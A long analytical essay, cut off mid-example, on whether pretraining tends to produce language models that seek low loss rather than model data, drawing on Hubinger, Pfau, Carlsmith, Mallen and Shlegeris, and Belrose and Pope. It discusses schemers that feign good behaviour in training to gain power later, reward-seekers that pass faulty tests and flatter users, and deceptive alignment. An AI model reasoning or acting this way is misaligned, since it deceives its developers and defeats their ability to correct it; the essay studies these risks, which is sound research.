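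Hubinger and colleagues used the simplicity argument to support the claim that pretraining is less likely than other kinds of training to produce deceptive models, not to show that it produces loss-seekers. A deceptive model doesn't have to store the training goal, because it can work out what the training rewards when needed. This makes the model much simpler to describe if the training goal is complicated, but only slightly simpler if the goal is just to predict. They also noted that pretraining doesn't directly encourage a model to care about the future, which a deceptive model must do.

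Hubinger and colleagues also say that the model needs some specification of what it is predicting, which they call its "camera". An ordinary predictor's camera might be whatever appears on certain websites from 2015 to 2022. For an agent that minimizes its cross-entropy loss, the camera is the contents of the training set, on the assumption that the model is in training. Without that assumption, the agent's goal would be undefined after deployment, when there would be no training set. The prediction goal is therefore less simple than the formula for the loss, and they are unsure how real models would fill in the rest.

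Simplicity is some reason to expect goals about prediction rather than unrelated goals, but very little reason to expect loss-seeking rather than data-modelling. "Output the best estimate of the next token" is about as short a description as "output whatever minimizes the expected loss". Unlike a data-modeller, a loss-seeker also has to identify itself as the model in training.

### Pfau's deduplication story

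Knowing about its training could give a model an advantage if that knowledge revealed something about the text to come. *Early situational awareness and its implications, a story* (Pfau, 2023) describes how this might happen. Developers often deduplicate their data before training, meaning they remove repeated passages. In Pfau's story, they do this by looking for identical passages of K tokens. Some passages will still match for K − 1 tokens and differ on the last.

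Suppose the model has already trained on one such passage and now sees K − 1 of its tokens in another document. A familiar passage would normally be likely to continue as before, but the developers would have removed this one if it had. A model that has learned this should shift probability away from the continuation it has already seen. In the story, the model recalls descriptions of deduplication from its training data and follows them as if they were instructions. At first it might do so only when the document discusses deduplication. Each successful shift lowers the loss, so the model learns to check for repeated passages more often, whatever the document is about.

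The story depends on several assumptions. The training data must include many passages that match until the last token, and more than one description of the deduplication procedure. The matching passages must be shorter than the model's context window. The model must train on each document only once, since on a second pass every passage would continue the same way. It must also be able to follow instructions, remember roughly what it has read, and sometimes recognize that it has seen a passage before. Pfau doesn't expect these assumptions ever to hold exactly, and he suggests looking for a more realistic set.

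He also warns that his setup breaks the standard assumption that the training program draws each example independently from the same distribution. Independent sampling may remove the incentive to use knowledge of deduplication, since a continuation that the model had already seen would be no less likely to appear again. Deduplication breaks independence because whether one passage stays in the data depends on what the others contain.

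One reader thought training would favour a more direct solution, in which the model learns to avoid repeating passages without recalling why. Recalling the reason takes a lot of computation, because within one pass through the network the model would have to retrieve the description of the procedure, work out its consequences, compare them with the current text, and still have enough layers left to change its prediction. Pfau replied that GPT-3.5, a model OpenAI released in 2022, probably had some of these abilities already, since following any instruction requires them. He agreed that learning to avoid duplicates directly was a plausible alternative in his example.

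Even if Pfau's account is right, the model has not become a loss-seeker, because its knowledge of deduplication changes its estimate of what the document contains, and a data-modeller with the same knowledge would make the same shift. The story does support the claim that understanding the training process can improve predictions. It also suggests how the use of such knowledge could spread, since a network that routinely retrieves facts about its training might come to use them in other ways. In the talk *“Situational Awareness” Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, Cotra imagines a model using such knowledge in creative and open-ended ways to improve its loss and reward. But the model in her example guesses what hired raters will like, and pretraining doesn't involve raters.

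### Two properties that help only together

The argument also has to explain how training could begin to produce a loss-seeker if the properties a loss-seeker needs are useless on their own. David Wheaton, writing as DavidW, raised a problem of this kind for deceptive alignment. A model has a reason to deceive only if it both has long-term goals and understands its training. If different parameters represent these two properties and the model has neither, slightly increasing one alone won't lower the loss, so the gradient points towards neither.

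Wheaton also argues, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, that a model that already understands its training would not gradually acquire longer-term goals. Pretraining is so long that caring slightly more about the future would not make it worthwhile for the model to wait for training to end. Meanwhile, this new concern would compete with the model's immediate performance, so gradient descent should push against it.

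DavidW's argument explicitly excludes models that aim only at low loss on the next token, which don't need long-term goals. But a similar problem might arise for them, because representing the loss and being disposed to act on it could each be useless without the other. Let *a* be how well the model represents its loss and *b* how strongly this representation influences its outputs, and suppose that together they reduce the loss by *c* × *a* × *b*, where *c* is a constant. The slope of the loss is then −*c* × *b* with respect to *a* and −*c* × *a* with respect to *b*. If *a* and *b* are both zero, both slopes are zero, so training changes neither.

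This obstacle disappears if the model acquires either property for another reason. Knowledge of training is useful for predicting research papers and computer code, so *a* could become positive even without *b*. If *a* reaches 0.5, the slope for *b* becomes −0.5*c*, and training begins to strengthen the disposition. DavidW grants that a pretrained model will have the basic concepts, but he thinks it would probably need further training to apply them to itself unless it could already reason in a general way.

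Networks also do not usually start with their parameters at exactly zero. If *a* and *b* are both 0.01, *c* is 1 and each training step moves them by 0.1 times the slope, both grow by 10 percent per step and reach 1 after about 48 steps. Networks constantly have to learn properties that work only in combination. For example, a computation in an early layer is useless until a later layer uses its result. If training could not find two properties that are useful only together, networks would not learn many of the things they do learn.

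The more serious difficulty is that *c*, the size of the benefit, is zero for a model that already predicts as well as it can, so the slopes are zero however large *a* and *b* are. DavidW's objection is therefore strong against the claim that training would build a deceptive model from nothing, but much weaker against the claim that training would strengthen a loss-seeking computation that already improved some predictions.

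### The cost of reasoning about loss

Any improvement also has to be worth the computation it takes. A network with a fixed number of layers can perform only so many successive steps for each token, and steps used for thinking about loss may not be available for thinking about France. In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimates how much computation similar thinking would take in models that feign good behaviour in training to gain power later. He supposes that a network performs fewer than 10,000 successive steps on an input and needs at least ten of them to decide to do well in training, which would take up about 0.1 percent of its computation.

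Carlsmith compares this extra reasoning with the parameters a model saves by having a simpler goal. He assumes that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a million of a model's trillion parameters, or 0.0001 percent. On these figures, the extra reasoning uses a much larger share of the computation than the share of parameters the simpler goal saves. He calls the calculation hazy, because a network might do some of the reasoning in parallel with other work, and both quantities may be too small to affect training. This uncertainty also weakens the simplicity argument for loss-seekers, because the differences in simplicity it relies on may be just as small.

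A model that aimed at low loss for its own sake would still have to reason about what would lower its loss, though it would not have to reason from a distant goal to good predictions. If this reasoning raised loss by 0.001 nats on every token by displacing other useful computation, and lowered it by 0.5 nats on one token in a thousand, the average reduction would be only 0.0005 nats, so training would tend to remove the reasoning. A model that reasoned about its loss only where this helped could keep most of the benefit while displacing little other computation. But the reasoning would then run very rarely, and it would lose the advantage claimed for it in the convergence argument, that a rule about scoring well applies everywhere.

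### A goal or a useful habit

Training could further reduce the computation needed by keeping the conclusion of the reasoning and discarding the reasoning. Gwern makes this point about the network with the levers. Once it has learned when to change levers, a very short program that counts recent rewards could replace its elaborate calculations. Carlsmith raises a similar possibility in a footnote. A model that repeatedly concludes that it should do well in training might store that conclusion, and gradient descent might then fix it in place and remove the goal that led to it.

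In pretraining, a loss-seeker would nearly always conclude that it should report its best estimate of the next token. A network that simply reports this estimate predicts equally well without needing to consider its loss. It is no longer a loss-seeker, because new beliefs about the scoring program would not change its outputs. The convergence argument might therefore be right about how a model came to use its knowledge of training but wrong about the kind of model that results.

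If some reasoning about loss did survive because it kept improving predictions, the model would not need to have low loss as a terminal goal. It might use the reasoning as it uses arithmetic, when it helps solve a problem, without wanting anything. Or it might have another goal that low loss would help it achieve. Training strengthens the reasoning because of its effect on the output, and that effect is the same in all three cases.

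The network with the levers had to keep tracking its rewards because the levers kept changing places. If the left lever had always given the reward, a fixed habit of pulling it would have earned as much reward with less computation. The pretraining loss uses the same formula on every document, so a model gains nothing from being ready to pursue a different one. Reinforcement learning can be more like the swapping levers when different tasks have different graders, because a model that works out what each grader rewards can earn more than one with any single fixed habit.

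## The view that training fixes behaviour and leaves the motive open

A model that works out what its grader rewards can earn the same reward as a model with a habit that happens to satisfy the grader. Some researchers conclude that knowing what scores well isn't enough to settle the argument between Turner and Christiano. On this view, training affects a model's reasons only where different reasons lead to different actions.

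### The behavioral selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research set out this view in 2025 as the "behavioral selection model". Mallen developed it further in the Redwood essay *Fitness-Seekers* (2026). It concerns cognitive patterns, which are computations inside a network that influence what it does, such as recalling the capital of France or checking what a grader will accept. Training gives some patterns more influence and others less, and Mallen and Shlegeris want to predict which ones will drive the network's behaviour in deployment.

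They do this by drawing a causal graph of the consequences a pattern's actions might have. For a model that learns to write code by reinforcement learning, the main path through the graph is roughly:

action → the code passes the tests → reward → an update that strengthens the pattern → influence in deployment → whatever that influence brings about

A pattern's actions can therefore cause the pattern itself to survive. Mallen and Shlegeris expect the surviving patterns to be those whose actions do most to give them influence in deployment, and they call such patterns "fit", as in biology. A pattern can be fit without aiming at anything on the graph.

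In this model, a motivation is a description of behaviour. A pattern seeks reward if it tends to choose actions that lead to reward, including in situations that did not occur in training. Mallen notes that the pattern need not reason about reward every time, because it can store most of its conclusions. It only has to behave "as though" it wants reward. This standard is looser than the test of changing a model's beliefs about its grader, but a completely fixed habit would fail both, because it would not change if the reward moved elsewhere.

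A reader made a similar point about chess in the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024). One could describe a chess program by giving a giant table of its moves in every circumstance, or by saying that it is trying to win. The second description is much shorter and is also useful for positions missing from the table.

### Different motives with the same score

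In the earlier example of 100 coding tasks, training selects against a model whose only motive is to write correct code, because it won't submit the five faulty solutions that would pass the tests. Mallen describes three families of motive that could lead a model to pass all 100.

A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, or wants something just before selection on the graph, such as reward. It submits the faulty solutions because they will pass. A schemer submits them too, but it wants influence in deployment as a means to something else, perhaps power many years later. Models in the remaining family have a patchwork of narrower motives, which Mallen calls a "kludge". Such a model might like working code, hard-code the expected answer out of habit when it can't solve a problem, and flatter users who seem to want flattery, all without caring about reward.

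Mallen does not claim that the list is complete or that real models will fit neatly into one family. The motive the developers intended may also become a candidate again if they change the training. In inoculation prompting, for example, developers instruct the model during training to exploit faulty tests. A model that wants to follow instructions could then also pass all 100 tasks.

Fitness-seekers can also differ in what they seek. Reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to its return, the sum of the rewards that follow it:

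return at step t = r(t) + γ × r(t+1) + γ² × r(t+2) + ...

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Developers of language models usually give a single reward at the end of an episode and set γ to 1, so that the reward counts fully for every action. An agent that cares only about the return on its present action then behaves like one that cares about the whole episode, so training can't favour either.

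Other details of training can select between such motives by making them lead to different actions. Many developers limit how far one update can change the probability of an action, often to about 20 percent. Beyond that limit, a higher return brings no more influence. An agent that gave up a lot for a very high return would therefore end up with less influence than one that aimed at influence directly.

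Adding more varied tasks to training doesn't necessarily rule out reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker that correctly anticipates its grader will do well on the new tasks too, so training has nothing to penalise. Mallen uses the term "implicit priors" for whatever decides between equally fit motives.

### Breadth of use and unused reasoning

One such prior favours a single goal that applies in every context, and the convergence argument also relies on it. It favours fitness-seekers and schemers over patchworks, because only some of the training strengthens each piece of a patchwork. But narrow pieces can form earlier. A habit of checking that code runs can earn reward before the model has learned that it has a grader, and once the model has enough such habits, few errors remain for a broader motive to correct. The importance of breadth therefore depends on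 how varied the training is and how well the early habits cover it.

Mallen's main reason for doubting that training produces schemers is that they need reasoning that training never uses. A schemer needs something like the rule "seek selection while it serves my goal, and otherwise do something else". During training, seeking selection always serves the goal, so the second half of the rule never affects behaviour. Mallen suggests that this half might atrophy, and that the schemer could then "forget" why it wanted to be selected and become an agent that wants influence for its own sake.

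Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, could cause this atrophy. If a parameter shrinks by 0.01 percent per step and nothing else acts on it, it keeps 37 percent of its size after 10,000 steps and less than 1 percent after 50,000. But a schemer might use the same parameters to compare plans in ordinary tasks, and training on those tasks would then maintain them. The atrophy argument is therefore convincing only for reasoning that uses parameters ordinary tasks don't need.

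The simple version of the argument also doesn't favour every kind of fitness-seeker over schemers, as Mallen accepts in a footnote. An agent that wants influence in deployment may be willing to give up reward if another route to influence opens up, and training may never use that willingness either.

Training might also select against a schemer's goals early on. Carlsmith observes that before a model understands its situation, it has no reason to hide or postpone such goals, so training will penalise them whenever they reduce its reward. The goals would have to develop later, or not reduce reward until the model understood enough to pursue reward as a means to them.

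### The number of possible goals

The best-known argument for expecting schemers is that there are so many possible ones. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith illustrates it with a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins. A model that does well without thinking about its training has to value gold coins or something that nearly always accompanies them, and a reward-seeker has to value reward. But a schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, since any of these goals could give it a reason to collect coins until it had more power. Schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers among the models that score well, so according to the argument, training will probably produce one. Carlsmith uses "reward" for any signal used to calculate training updates, so the argument would also apply to pretraining.

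Carlsmith himself is unsure how to justify the conclusion. The conclusion seems to assume that training picks among individual models at random, when training may favour some kinds of model over others. He compares this to guessing where Bob had dinner. If there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one but Bob prefers Mexican food, the ratio is a poor guide to his choice.

Training might easily overcome even an enormous ratio. If there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent could halve the possibilities, 100 steps would cancel the ratio. Carlsmith understands that a large training run may contain more than a million steps. He is persuaded instead by a weaker, "hazy" version of the argument. Since many different goals would lead to scheming, he gives scheming substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think that training avoids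 it.

Belrose and Pope reject both versions because similar reasoning would imply that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems with two numbers of up to four digits. There are 19,999 possible answers, so if training were equally likely to find any function that fits the 992 examples, the network would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each new problem right. Real networks do much better, and wider ones usually generalise better than narrow ones, although they can represent more functions that fit the examples but fail on new problems.

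There are bad solutions that gradient descent could find. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who produced some by rewarding networks for failing on data outside the training set. These networks classified their training data almost perfectly but got less than 53 percent of the test data right, where guessing would give 50. Ordinary training reached 98.5 percent, even though it passed close to many of the bad solutions.

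Several commenters replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Their parody counts functions, meaning complete lists of inputs and outputs, but a network is more like a program, and many programs can compute the same function. One commenter imagined a program with one megabyte of memory, or 8 million bits. If a table of training examples takes up half the memory, the other half can contain anything, so there are about 2^4,000,000 such programs. If a simple rule for addition takes up one kilobyte, there are about 2^7,992,000 programs that contain the rule. Counted this way, far more programs generalise than memorise.

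This is a good reply to the parody, but it doesn't justify the argument from the number of possible goals. The commenter got the opposite answer by counting programs instead of functions, so a count is informative only if gradient descent chooses among the things counted in roughly the way the count assumes. As another commenter pointed out, Carlsmith had already said that the argument needs some account of what training tends to favour. The number of possible schemers is a reason to take the possibility of scheming seriously, but we can't infer from it how probable scheming is.

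Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a hidden goal. They think it learns many heuristics that operate in particular contexts, and that people may describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal. If so, we would expect a patchwork. But they leave open which heuristics become more influential in unfamiliar situations. The behavioral selection model uses motives to predict this, so it still works if goals are only patterns in behaviour.

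### Inductive bias as the deciding factor

If several motives fit the training equally well, which one the model learns depends on inductive bias. No amount of data removes this dependence. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) explains that logic alone does not imply any relationship between data a learner has seen and data it has not, so every learner that generalises must rely on assumptions.

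Researchers know little about what those assumptions are in large networks. According to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), most measures of complexity are difficult to apply and too coarse even to distinguish one network architecture from another. These measures are therefore unlikely to show whether training favours a loss-seeker over a data-modeller, because the two may differ only in a small part of their computation.

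Experiments with small agents show that inductive bias can produce orderly preferences where training leaves them undetermined. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them on another target. No training maze for these agents contained two objects, so training did not determine which of two objects an agent should prefer. The researchers then offered them 276 different pairs, with 100 attempts at each.

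The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object from some of an agent's choices, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Agents also kept some preference for features of their earlier target after training on a new one, and when the two targets shared a feature, reversing the order of training could significantly change the final preferences. The agents were small image-processing networks, and the experiment tested preferences between objects, not between a task and its reward. But it shows that a motive can be predictable from the network and its history even when the training objective doesn't determine it.

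In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied language models that behave badly in many situations after further training on a narrow set of examples. The models' internal activity on the test questions before this training predicted how well they behaved on those questions afterwards. The researchers also varied the learning schedule in one such training setup, but found no strong cases in which a model behaved better overall at a similar or lower training loss. So even if the loss leaves a model's wider behaviour open in principle, changing the course of training doesn't necessarily change that behaviour.

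The behavioral selection model doesn't predict which bias will dominate, or that training will find the fittest possible pattern. It also leaves out what happens when an AI system thinks about its goals and revises them. Mallen thinks this reflection might shape the motives of AI systems more than selection does.

### The causal graph in pretraining

Mallen and Shlegeris built their graph for reinforcement learning, and the following extension to pretraining is not theirs. The corresponding path is:

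probabilities for the next token → loss on that token → parameter update → influence on later outputs → whatever that influence brings about

A language model in pretraining has fewer things to aim at than a coding model trained with rewards. The coding model can aim at working code, at passing the tests or at looking successful, all of which come between its action and its reward. The language model predicts text that already exists, so its output affects nothing in the world before the program scores it.

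Pretraining also preserves patterns differently from reinforcement learning, where high reward makes an action more likely. An accurate prediction produces only a small update, so a pattern in pretraining survives largely by leaving gradient descent little to correct. The update doesn't depend on the recorded value of the loss, so if a model somehow falsified that value without changing its probabilities, this wouldn't help preserve the pattern that led it to do so.

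The kinds of model in this debate have the following places on the graph:

| Kind of model | What it aims at | Nearest family | Reasoning that ordinary pretraining may never use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal loss-seeker | Low loss | Fitness-seeker | "If the scoring changed, I would change my output" |
| Instrumental loss-seeker | Something its influence could bring about | Schemer | The same, and "I will predict well only while this serves my goal" |
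| Data-modeller with a general model of the world | Nothing on the path | None | None of this kind |
| Patchwork of predictive habits | Nothing on the path | Patchwork | None of this kind |

The patchwork also counts as a data-modeller, unless some of its pieces respond to beliefs about the loss. A single model could combine several of these kinds.

None of Mallen's three families corresponds well to the data-modeller with a general model of the world, because in pretraining, unlike in the coding example, a model does no worse by simply doing the task. This data-modeller's method is also as broad as a loss-seeker's, since it can estimate the next token in any document. Breadth might favour either of them over a patchwork, but it doesn't favour the loss-seeker over this kind of data-modeller.

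The atrophy argument, however, counts against the loss-seeker. Mallen uses it against schemers because they reach the same actions as reward-seekers through an extra step. A loss-seeker also takes an extra step when it considers how the program will score its probabilities, and this step might atrophy unless it sometimes improves a prediction. Mallen also thinks that, because computation is limited, seeking the return on each action is somewhat less plausible when an action is a single token, as every output is in pretraining. One commenter who defended counting arguments against Belrose and Pope still considered deceptive alignment unlikely in models that have only been pretrained.

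## Whether pretraining can tell a loss-seeker from a data-modeller

The atrophy argument assumes that reasoning about the score almost never changes a prediction. For the standard pretraining loss, this follows from the mathematics. Suppose that 70 percent of the training documents that reach a certain point continue with token A and 30 percent with token B. A model that reports exactly these probabilities has an expected loss of

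−0.7 × ln 0.7 − 0.3 × ln 0.3 = 0.611 nats.

Its expected loss rises to 0.765 if it reports 0.9 and 0.1 instead, and to 0.693 if it hedges by reporting 0.5 for each token.

The same is true whatever the probabilities are. If p is the true probability of each token and q is the probability the model reports, then

expected loss = −Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q), summed over the vocabulary.

The first term on the right is the entropy of the true distribution, which measures how unpredictable the text is. It is 0.611 nats here and doesn't depend on the model's output. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. It is 0.154 nats for the model that outputs 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so outputting the true distribution gives the lowest expected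 loss.

If a loss-seeker and a data-modeller both believe A has a probability of 0.7, both will report 0.7. If both wrongly believe the probability is 0.6, both will report 0.6 and have the same loss. Two models that know the same things and use them equally well therefore have the same loss throughout pretraining, not just at the end.

### Confidence as a possible sign of motive

The loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, and gradient descent adjusts a model's confidence whether or not the model represents that penalty. Carefully set confidence therefore doesn't distinguish a loss-seeker from a data-modeller. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, prove that once training reaches a point where small parameter changes no longer lower the loss, the average entropy of the model's predictions equals its average loss on the training data.

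The proof relies on a network being able to multiply all its logits by a common factor, which makes every prediction more or less confident. If the predictions are too confident on average, shrinking the logits lowers the loss, so training has not yet settled. In the example, the model that reports 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.765 nats, but the entropy of its prediction is 0.325 nats. For the model that reports 0.7 and 0.3, both are 0.611 nats.

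Developers usually stop pretraining before it converges, so the result might not have applied to real models. Zucchet and Linderman tested it on OLMo 2 and Pythia, two families of language models with public training data, and found that entropy and loss matched closely after pretraining. After OLMo 2 was trained further on example responses, the two matched on the new data but no longer on the pretraining text.

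This result weakens one reason that representing the loss might be useful to a model. In the earlier example, a component lowered a probability from 0.98 to 0.9 because it represented the penalty for confident mistakes. Training already removes overconfidence on average by rescaling the logits. The result concerns only the average, so a model could still be overconfident in some contexts and underconfident in others. But a component that corrected this would need information about which contexts were which, and that is information about text.

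### Equal predictions, different updates

A training step may change the two kinds of model differently, even though they get the same score. Each step starts from the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes this error signal as pointing from the model's prediction to the token that occurred, so two models that make the same prediction receive the same signal.

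What the signal does to the model depends on the network's internals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives an approximate formula for how one step on a text x, followed by the token y, changes the model's predictions on another text x′:

change in log-probabilities on x′ ≈ −η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

Here η is the step size and G is the error signal. The term A converts changes in the logits into changes in the log-probabilities, and depends only on the model's current prediction for x′. K measures how much the parameters that affect the logits on x also affect them on x′. Two networks with identical outputs can have very different values of K.

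Two models that give the same output and receive the same error signal can change by different amounts in one training step. In one tiny model, the logit for "Paris" is a single parameter equal to 2. In another, it is the product of two parameters, 1 and 2. For both, the slope of the loss with respect to the logit is −0.4 and the step size is 0.1. The step raises the single parameter to 2.04. In the second model, the slope for each parameter is −0.4 times the value of the other, so the step raises them to 1.08 and 2.04. Their product is now 2.20, which means the second model's logit has moved about five times as far as the first's.

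A loss-seeker and a data-modeller that have made the same predictions on every document so far could therefore make different ones after training on the next. For example, a step on the sentence about France might alter a loss-seeker's general reasoning about scores, and so change some of its predictions on unrelated texts. Pretraining could therefore affect the two models differently, but this doesn't imply that it favours either. The effect depends on how each network implements its computations, and the same motive could be implemented in many ways.

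The difference disappears, on average, for models that report exactly the true distribution. In the first example, the slope for A's logit is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3 when A occurs and +0.7 when B occurs. A occurs 70 percent of the time, so the average slope is 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. This stays zero when multiplied by any K, so the expected update from the loss is zero for both kinds of model.

Individual training steps move the parameters back and forth, and this noise can affect which internal arrangement a network ends up with. *Learning the identity* (2026) studies simple networks that learn to reproduce their input. Each layer could simply pass the input on, but the trained networks often had layers that changed it considerably and cancelled out when combined. Training from different starting points favoured the same characteristic arrangements. The theory covers only very simple models,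 though some similar effects appeared in more complicated ones.

Networks with the same output can also differ much more than this. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares two networks that produce the same image of a skull. The one found by open-ended search represented the image in a far more orderly way than the one trained by gradient descent. Neither network had anything like a motive, so we can't learn from these experiments whether gradient noise would favour loss-seeking. They do show that identical behaviour is poor evidence of identical internals, and that the training method can influence a network's internals even when the target output is the same.

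### Nine kinds of predictor

Performance can still rule out some possibilities. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues list nine things that a language model might be internally, and eliminate those that they think could not predict well enough. They consider only models that are good enough at prediction to perform other cognitive tasks at a human level or above. They eliminate four of the nine:

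- A loose collection of heuristics, because predicting agents such as humans should require some degree of optimization.
- A model of which tokens tend to follow which, because good prediction requires a model of the world.
- A simulator that picks one person at a time from a repertoire, because what people write depends on their surroundings and on other people.
- An agent that pursues a stand-in for prediction, such as grammatical correctness, because the stand-in will eventually lead to worse predictions.

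The reason for eliminating the grammar-seeker is the most convincing of these. "Paris" and "Lyon" are both grammatical continuations of "The capital of France is", so an agent that cared only about grammar would have no reason to prefer "Paris", and training would correct it. Hubinger and colleagues accept that such agents might exist early in training. The case against heuristics is weaker, since a large enough collection of them might include some that search or plan. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that some versions of the heuristics hypothesis are still plausible if they account for the fairly complex mechanisms that researchers have already found in language models.

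Hubinger and colleagues compare the remaining five by asking what "camera" each model tracks and how it turns its predictions about that camera into an output. The camera comes from a thought experiment about a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the vault's camera, a model that predicts the camera's images will predict a picture of the diamond, even if it has information about the theft. For a language model, the camera is the whole process that turns events in the world into text on the internet, then collects and filters that text to produce the training tokens.

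| Internal structure | What its camera shows | How it chooses an output |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that minimises its cross-entropy loss | The contents of the training set, assuming that the model is in training | It minimises the loss it expects on those contents |
| Agent that maximises long-run accuracy | Prompts over a long period and their correct continuations | It adopts the policy with the best total accuracy |
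| Deceptive agent that seeks power | Whatever it ultimately wants, such as the number of paperclips | It picks the output that leads to most of this |
| General inductor | Many possible sources of data, weighted by how well they fit the text so far | It combines their predictions according to those weights |
| Predictive model of the world | A physical source of text, such as certain websites from 2015 to 2022 | It reports what the source will probably show next |

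The first of these is a loss-seeker, while the general inductor and the predictive model of the world are data-modellers. The deceptive agent is an instrumental loss-seeker if it predicts well because it expects that training would otherwise change it. Hubinger and colleagues think the deceptive agent is the only serious candidate whose goal isn't some form of prediction. An agent with any other kind of goal would have to predict well as a means to that goal or give up some accuracy to pursue it, and training removes agents that give up accuracy.

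During training, the loss-seeker's camera and the data-modeller's camera can show the same text. The loss-seeker's camera tracks the training set as such, while the data-modeller's tracks a source of text that happens to supply it. If the two models have the same beliefs about that text, the divergence result implies that they report the same probabilities, so the criterion that eliminated the grammar-seeker can't eliminate either of them. Hubinger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the two data-modellers. They expect that we can learn how a model gets from its understanding of the world to its predictions only by examining the inside of the network, not by theoretical analysis.

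### Training data that differ from the world

If situational awareness, such as knowing how developers prepare the training data, improves predictions, then pretraining might seem able to favour a model that thinks about its training over one that simply models text. *Early situational awareness and its implications, a story* gives the example of knowing about a deduplication procedure. Some invented numbers show which models this knowledge separates.

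Suppose 45 web pages begin with "The bridge will reopen on". On 36 of them, all copies of one press release, the next word is "Monday". The other nine are separate reports that continue with "Tuesday" and then differ from one another. "Monday" has a frequency of 36/45, or 0.8. The developers then remove duplicate pages, leaving one copy of the press release and all nine reports, so the frequency of "Monday" in the training data falls to 1/10, or 0.1.

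A model that predicts the frequencies on the web gives "Monday" 0.8 and "Tuesday" 0.2. Its expected loss on the training data is

−0.1 × ln 0.8 − 0.9 × ln 0.2 = 1.47 nats.

A model that predicts the frequencies in the training data gives "Monday" 0.1 and "Tuesday" 0.9, and its expected loss is

−0.1 × ln 0.1 − 0.9 × ln 0.9 = 0.33 nats.

This difference is large, so gradient descent would strongly favour the second model. But that model could be either a loss-seeker or a data-modeller that treats the developers' filter as part of how the data was produced. Deduplication separates both of these from a model of the world, but it doesn't separate them from each other.

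The second model doesn't need information about deduplication. If it trains repeatedly on the ten remaining pages, gradient descent will move its probabilities towards 0.1 and 0.9 because those are the frequencies in the pages. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) notes that such frequencies are a good guide to the real task when the data represent it well. Information about the filter helps only where the model must predict the filter's effects on a passage before learning them from examples.

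Jacob Pfau, who wrote the deduplication story, raised this kind of case in a comment on the forum version of *Conditioning Predictive Models*. Hubinger and colleagues had written that situational awareness is "only minimally relevant" to performance in pretraining. Pfau expected its benefits to grow as developers cleaned their data more strictly. Hubinger replied that situational awareness does matter in pretraining, but less than in settings such as reinforcement learning, where the model acts directly in the world. He pointed to a list of ways it could improve predictions. For instance, a model might predict another AI system's text by examining its own workings, or recognise its own earlier output in the data.

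Pfau seems right that the benefit could grow, but a data-modeller could use everything on Hubinger's list. Pretraining may therefore favour models that encode a lot about their own training without favouring those that aim at low loss.

### Changing how the program scores predictions

As in the earlier test with "Lyon", a loss-seeker and a data-modeller would give different outputs if reporting the true probabilities no longer minimized expected loss. Suppose the loss is one minus the probability the model gave to the correct token, instead of minus its logarithm. If the true probabilities are 0.7 for token A and 0.3 for token B, reporting them gives an expected loss of 1 − (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.42. Giving A a probability of 1 lowers the expected loss to 0.30. A loss-seeker that knew about this rule would report 1 for A, while a data-modeller would still report 0.7.

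Developers sometimes use a milder change called label smoothing, which treats the correct answer as slightly uncertain. With two possible tokens and a smoothing level of 0.1, the token that occurred gets a target of 0.95 and the other gets 0.05. If token A's true probability is 0.7, its average target is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68, so reporting 0.68 gives the lowest average loss. The difference from 0.7 would be hard to detect, and reporting 0.68 instead lowers the loss by only about 0.001 nats. The difference is larger for confident predictions. If A's true probability is 0.99, the best report is 0.941, and reporting 0.99 raises the loss from 0.224 to 0.281 nats.

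However, training a model from the start with either of these losses would not show whether it is a loss-seeker or a data-modeller. Gradient descent would move a data-modeller's outputs to 1 or 0.68, just as it moves them to 0.7 under the ordinary loss, even if the model didn't know that anything unusual was happening. Changing the loss is informative only if the model learns of the new rule some other way, such as by reading about it, and its outputs change before gradient descent has had time to adjust them.

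Developers can also exclude some tokens from the loss. They often do this when training a model on conversations, so that only the assistant's replies count. A data-modeller that could identify the excluded tokens would still report its estimates for them. A loss-seeker that could identify them would have no reason to do so, and might use the computation to prepare for later tokens that do count. But it would also have no reason to predict the excluded tokens badly, and might keep predicting them well out of habit. Poor predictions on these tokens would therefore be some evidence of loss-seeking, but good predictions would be only weak evidence against it.

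### Giving up accuracy to make later text easier

Some loss-seekers might also accept a worse prediction now if it made the rest of the text easier to predict. Suppose the next token is equally likely to be A or B. After A, the following ten tokens are certain. After B, each of the ten is equally likely to be either of two tokens, which adds 0.693 nats of loss per token. The total loss on the ten tokens averages 3.47 nats.

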